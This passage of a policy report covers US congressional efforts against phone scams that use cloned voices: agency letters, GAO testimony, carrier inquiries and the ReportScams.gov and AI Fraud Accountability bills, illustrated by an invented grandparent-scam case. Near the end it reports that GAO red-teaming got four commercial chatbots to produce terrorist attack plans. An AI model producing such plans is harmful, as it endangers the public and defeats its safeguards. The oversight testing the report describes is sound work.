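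How much the safeguards would help depends on the scammer. Cost matters a great deal to those who contact thousands of people. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told senators on behalf of Consumer Reports that researchers had used free AI services to cut the cost of a personalized phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. Small obstacles could make mass scams less attractive. Grandparent scammers have more reason to put up with them, because a single success can bring in $20,000. An organized gang would probably find someone to set up the software, while a lone scammer might give up or go back to disguising their own voice by sobbing over a bad connection.

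## Federal agencies, phone carriers and proposed laws

When voice-cloning companies can't stop a scammer, phone carriers may still be able to block the call, and police may catch whoever collects the money. Hassan has spent much of her investigation on these later stages, often working with Republicans.

### The December 2025 letters to agencies

In December 2025, Hassan and three other leaders of the Joint Economic Committee wrote to the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, the Treasury and State, and to the FTC. Her co-signers were Schweikert, Republican vice chairman Eric Schmitt and Don Beyer, the committee's senior House Democrat. The four asked about compounds in Southeast Asia where gangs run online scams, often using the forced labor of trafficked workers. Americans lost an estimated $10 billion to scams run from these compounds in 2024, according to the committee.

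The letter to the Treasury contains nine requests. The four leaders asked which American technology companies, including AI companies, the department works with and what data those companies provide. They also asked about the department's budget and staff for this work, how it measures success, and how much money it had saved or returned to victims. They set a deadline of January 21, 2026.

They wrote about AI mainly as a tool for producing text and did not mention voice cloning. Their example was a report by an AI company that scammers in Cambodia had used its technology to write personalized messages in English and keep conversations going on social media. A complete answer would still show whether the Treasury works with any voice-cloning company.

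### The March 2026 hearing

Schweikert and Hassan led a Joint Economic Committee hearing on scams on March 25, 2026. The committee's Republican summary, *ICYMI*, lists overseas compounds, coordination among agencies and the economic effects of scams as the hearing's main subjects.

Bagdoyan (2026), in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, told the committee that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, each largely on its own. Bagdoyan is a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Officials at the 13 agencies knew of no government-wide strategy, and GAO could not find one either.

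In April 2025, GAO made 16 recommendations to the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The table shows how the FBI and FTC responded to the main ones.

| Recommendation | FBI | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Lead a government-wide strategy (FBI only) | Agreed; said it would need more money and changes to the law | Said a strategy could help if it had significant resources |
| Make complaint data more consistent | Agreed; will explore shared categories of scams | Took no position; will explore improvements |
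| Estimate the number and cost of the scams reported to it | Agreed; will explore options | Took no position; will review its categories, which GAO considers insufficient |
| Help produce one national estimate, including unreported scams | Disagreed; said this would divert law enforcement resources | Took no position; pointed to its existing estimate of fraud losses |
| Help develop a common definition of a scam | Disagreed; said it can't compel other agencies to adopt one | Took no position; said the Federal Reserve's definition doesn't match its legal duties |

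The CFPB said it would watch what the other agencies did before deciding whether to act, and that it first needed agreed definitions, which the FBI has declined to help create. Bagdoyan said none of the three agencies had specified whether its planned actions were under way or when they might start. GAO (2025) lists its recommendation for a national strategy as still open.

The dispute over definitions affects the data on cloned voices. The FBI's online complaint form has no field for the type of scam, so victims describe what happened in their own words and analysts classify it later. Adding a simple question, such as whether the caller sounded like someone the victim knew, would probably give the FBI better figures on voice clones.

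Bagdoyan cited Australia as evidence that coordination can work. Its government set up a National Anti-Scam Centre and credited it with a 13.1% fall in reported losses from 2022 to 2023, though the fall could have had other causes. The United States has no comparable figure because its agencies don't count scams in the same way.

At the hearing, Hassan got Gregory Heeb of the FBI and Lois Greisman of the FTC to agree to work with her office on simplifying reporting, according to her office's *Senator Hassan Secures Commitments from FBI & Department of Justice*. "It is confusing," Heeb said of the current system.

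She also raised the case of a man from Derry, New Hampshire, whose mother lost $80,000 to callers posing as the FBI. He had compiled evidence for the FBI and his mother's bank but didn't know whether federal authorities had done anything with it. Heeb promised that the FBI would contact the man that week, which was the most specific promise Hassan obtained and the only one with a deadline.

Her third exchange was with Karen Seifert, who directs the Scam Center Strike Force, a group of federal agencies that investigates the compounds in Southeast Asia. Hassan said that New Hampshire police officers her office had contacted didn't know the group existed. Seifert agreed to discuss this with Hassan's office and admitted that "we haven't had that pathway so far."

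Local police are especially important in grandparent scams. The caller may be on another continent, but in the Bedford case someone had to come to the house for the cash. Officers can arrest a courier, and they could tell federal investigators about the callers if they knew whom to contact.

### The letter to phone carriers

On May 20, 2026, Schweikert and Hassan wrote to AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to ask how they collect data on scams, monitor for them and act against the people responsible (Kinetz and Linderman, 2026, *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more*). The two lawmakers told the companies that "too much of the burden of detection is falling on customers." Schweikert chaired the committee, so his signature gave this letter more weight than the ones Hassan sent alone to voice-cloning companies in April.

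Kinetz and Linderman quoted no reply from the three carriers. Josh Bercu of USTelecom, a trade association, said that phone companies trace scam calls, disrupt illegal activity and help the police, and that preventing scams "requires a coordinated, inter-industry approach."

Under the TRACED Act, a 2019 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already requires large phone carriers to authenticate caller ID. The carrier where a call begins vouches for the caller's right to use the number by adding a digital signature, which the receiving carrier verifies. This makes it harder for scammers to display the number of a bank or a victim's grandson.

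The check verifies the phone number but not the voice. In the invented case of Carol and her grandson Ben, the call would pass if the scammer used a number that the scammer was entitled to use. The scammer could then say that Ben's phone had broken in the crash, which would plausibly explain why Carol didn't recognize the number.

The industry's figures on blocked calls are also hard to apply to this kind of scam. CTIA, which represents wireless companies, says carriers flag or block 45 billion scam calls a year. YouMail, which sells call blocking, counted more than 50 billion robocalls to Americans in 2025. Not all robocalls are scams, so comparing the two figures doesn't show what share of scam calls gets through. Filters that look for numbers making thousands of calls would probably miss a scammer who calls one grandmother.

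Members and witnesses at a July 2026 Senate Aging Committee hearing discussed an approach aimed more directly at cloned voices. According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, Congress could require phone companies to disclose where a call comes from, to help people identify voice clones. A warning that a call began overseas would help Carol if "Ben" claimed to be at a police station in Manchester, but it wouldn't help if the caller was in New York.

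Consumer advocates want carriers to face financial consequences. Eden Iscil of the National Consumers League told Kinetz and Linderman that companies won't do enough until they "feel some type of liability." Some carriers sell call filtering as a premium service, which gives them an incentive to do less. Schweikert and Hassan could expose such conflicts by requesting data in letters, but letters could not change the incentives.

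Hassan later put similar questions to Trump Mobile, the Trump family's much smaller phone venture. She asked how the company and its partners keep scammers from abusing their services, according to the Joint Economic Committee.

### The October 2026 report

On October 27, Hassan and Beyer released the Joint Economic Committee minority's report on federal agencies and scams. In announcing it, the committee's Democrats said they had found "both shortcomings and steps forward." The Republicans who had signed the letters to agencies did not join in issuing the report.

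The main shortcoming was a lack of coordination. Hassan and Beyer found that partnerships with private companies were fragmented and voluntary, and that the government had no combined record of the money it had seized from overseas compounds or returned to victims, according to ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The agencies' answers show why such a record would be difficult to assemble:

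| Agency | What it reported | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Returned $336 million to scam victims in 2025 | Calendar year |
| FTC | Returned $1.83 billion to fraud victims in fiscal 2025 | Could not say how much had gone to overseas compounds |
| Secret Service | Returned more than $770 million in fiscal 2024 and 2025 | Two years combined, and many kinds of fraud |
| State Department | Foreign police it supports had seized "low hundreds of millions of dollars" | Seizures, not refunds; referred Congress to other departments for details |

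The first three figures total about $2.9 billion, roughly a sixth of the nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. That fraction overstates the agencies' results because the $2.9 billion includes two years of Secret Service refunds and covers some frauds that had nothing to do with the internet. None of the agencies reported how much it had recovered for victims of cloned-voice calls.

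Hassan and Beyer also criticized State Department cuts that ended an anti-scam program training police in Bangladesh to investigate cyberfraud. The department replied that it "has the tools it needs" and that 60 employees in the US and Asia spend significant time on the compounds. But Hassan told Marketplace that it was unclear how many people and how much money agencies devote to scams, which suggests that the December questions about budgets and staff did not get complete answers.

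Hassan sent a separate letter to the Secret Service that autumn, the Joint Economic Committee reported. The White House had reportedly diverted more than $400 million from the agency to construction projects, and she asked how this had affected its work against scams.

The report's central recommendation was for Congress to pass pending legislation that would require a single federal strategy and create one place for victims to report losses and get help. ABC News also reported that Justice Department officials wanted companies to do more to prevent scams. Unlike the EU, the UK, Australia and Singapore, the US has not made technology, phone or financial companies potentially liable for doing too little.

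The public account of these findings mentions AI only briefly. Hassan told the Associated Press that criminal groups "exploit U.S. technology, including AI" and called on Congress, the administration and private companies to strengthen their efforts. The story mentions no finding about voice-cloning companies and no recommendation that they verify consent or watermark their audio.

### The ReportScams.gov Act

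Hassan's own bill closely matches the report's main recommendation. She and Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, introduced the ReportScams.gov Act on June 15, 2026. The bill went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (U.S. Senate, *ReportScams.gov Act*, 2026) and does not appear to have advanced since.

The bill would put the White House budget office in charge of a government-wide goal to reduce scams. The office would have 90 days to form a steering committee that includes 12 named agencies. The committee would then have another 90 days to write an action plan with a common definition of a scam, a standard list of scam types, an estimate of their number and cost, and a four-year target for reducing both. The FBI had declined to help develop the definition and estimate voluntarily.

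The committee would also have a year from the bill's passage to open a website, reportscams.gov. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's one-page summary, *ReportScams.gov Act*, gives the example of a tax scam, which a victim could report to the FBI, the FTC, the Internal Revenue Service or the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Hassan argued in her office's *Senators Hassan, Scott Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish ReportScams.Gov* that this "maze of agencies and websites" leads some victims not to report at all.

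Suppose Carol discovers the fraud after giving $9,000 to the courier. She would describe the call on the website, which would send her report to the relevant federal agencies and her state's police. She would receive a copy, a tracking number, a list of the agencies that received the report, and an estimate of which ones might contact her. Such a list would have been useful to the man from Derry, although he still would not have known from it whether anyone was investigating.

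The U.S. Senate's *ReportScams.gov Act* has gaps that matter in a case like Carol's. It requires the website to ask agencies to contact victims quickly, but it doesn't require the agencies to do so. The website would tell Carol that she could contact her local police, but it would not send them her report. Speed may be important because scammers who succeed once often try again. In Bedford, the callers demanded another $15,000, and a prompt report might help officers meet the next courier.

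The bill does not mention AI or place any duty on voice-cloning companies. The website would have to explain how scammers impersonate government agencies and organizations such as banks, but not how they impersonate relatives. The steering committee could cover grandparent scams in its regular updates on recent trends and make cloned-voice calls one of its standard scam types. The website would not notify the company whose software made the clone, so the company could keep serving the scammer until the police contacted it.

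The FCC, which regulates phone carriers, is not among the 12 named agencies, though the committee's leaders could add it. The bill provides no new money, although the FBI has said a national strategy would need additional funding. It would let agencies transfer up to $10 million a year to one another and hire specialists more quickly.

Hassan told Marketplace that the bill would help the government "detect scams in real time" and shut them down faster. Faster reporting and better data could help with that, but the bill doesn't create a system for monitoring calls or payments, so in Carol's case the government would learn of the scam only when she reported it.

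Other lawmakers have competing plans. Scott also co-sponsored the National Strategy for Combating Scams Act, introduced in December 2025. *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the House had advanced a bill for a task force of several agencies, although a senior Democrat questioned whether a weakened FTC could handle the work. In November, *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* (Schoeff, 2026) described another proposal, from Republican senator Katie Britt. If Congress passed several of these bills without reconciling them, it could create new confusion about who was in charge.

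### A crime of digital impersonation

Two other senators, Republican Tim Sheehy and Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester, introduced the AI Fraud Accountability Act (S. 3982) in March 2026. It would make it a federal crime to use a "digital impersonation" to defraud someone, according to Biometric Update. Republican Vern Buchanan and Democrat Darren Soto introduced a companion bill in the House.

| | ReportScams.gov Act | AI Fraud Accountability Act |
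|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| AI voices | Not mentioned | Covers fabricated audio of real or imaginary people |
| Penalties | None | Up to three years in prison, forfeiture and FTC enforcement |
| Standards | Common definition and categories of scams | Best practices for detecting, preventing and tracing digital impersonations |

Because the bill includes imaginary people, it could cover stock AI voices. A scammer who used one to play an invented bank employee would not be copying anyone, but could still be presenting an imaginary person as real. The bill would also apply to offenders abroad, although American prosecutors would need another country's help to arrest them.

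The new crime might be hard to prove because a prosecutor using S. 3982, unlike the prosecutors in the Diallo case, would have to show how the scammer produced the voice. Federal wire fraud law already carries a sentence of up to 20 years and doesn't require proof that the scammer used AI, so many prosecutors would probably prefer it.

The standards group might have more effect on companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would have 30 days to assemble experts, law enforcement officials and industry representatives. It would then publish best practices and update them every year. The group could recommend consent verification or watermarks. But the bill, as Biometric Update describes it, does not require voice-cloning companies to follow the recommendations, and its criminal ban applies to people who intend to defraud.

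Biometric Update called Hassan's letters and the bill "complementary," because the companies' answers could help Congress decide whether voluntary safeguards are working. It did not list Hassan among the bill's sponsors, and she does not seem to have said publicly whether she supports it. She also does not appear to have proposed a law requiring consent verification or watermarks, although she asked the companies about both.

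### The Homeland Security Committee

Hassan will have more power in January 2027, when she is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. She is preparing hearings on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator Vows AI Hearings After Watchdog Gets Platforms to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2026). The immediate reason is national security. At her request, GAO investigated how people could misuse commercial AI. Its investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four produced plans for a terrorist attack in the US.

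The Associated Press did not report that the hearings would cover voice cloning. But as chair, Hassan could call voice-cloning companies to testify, and her party's majority could vote to subpoena any that refused. She could also reintroduce the ReportScams.gov Act in the new Congress and bring it to a committee vote. She would have less control over a bill requiring companies to verify consent, because it would probably go to the Commerce Committee, as S. 3982 did.
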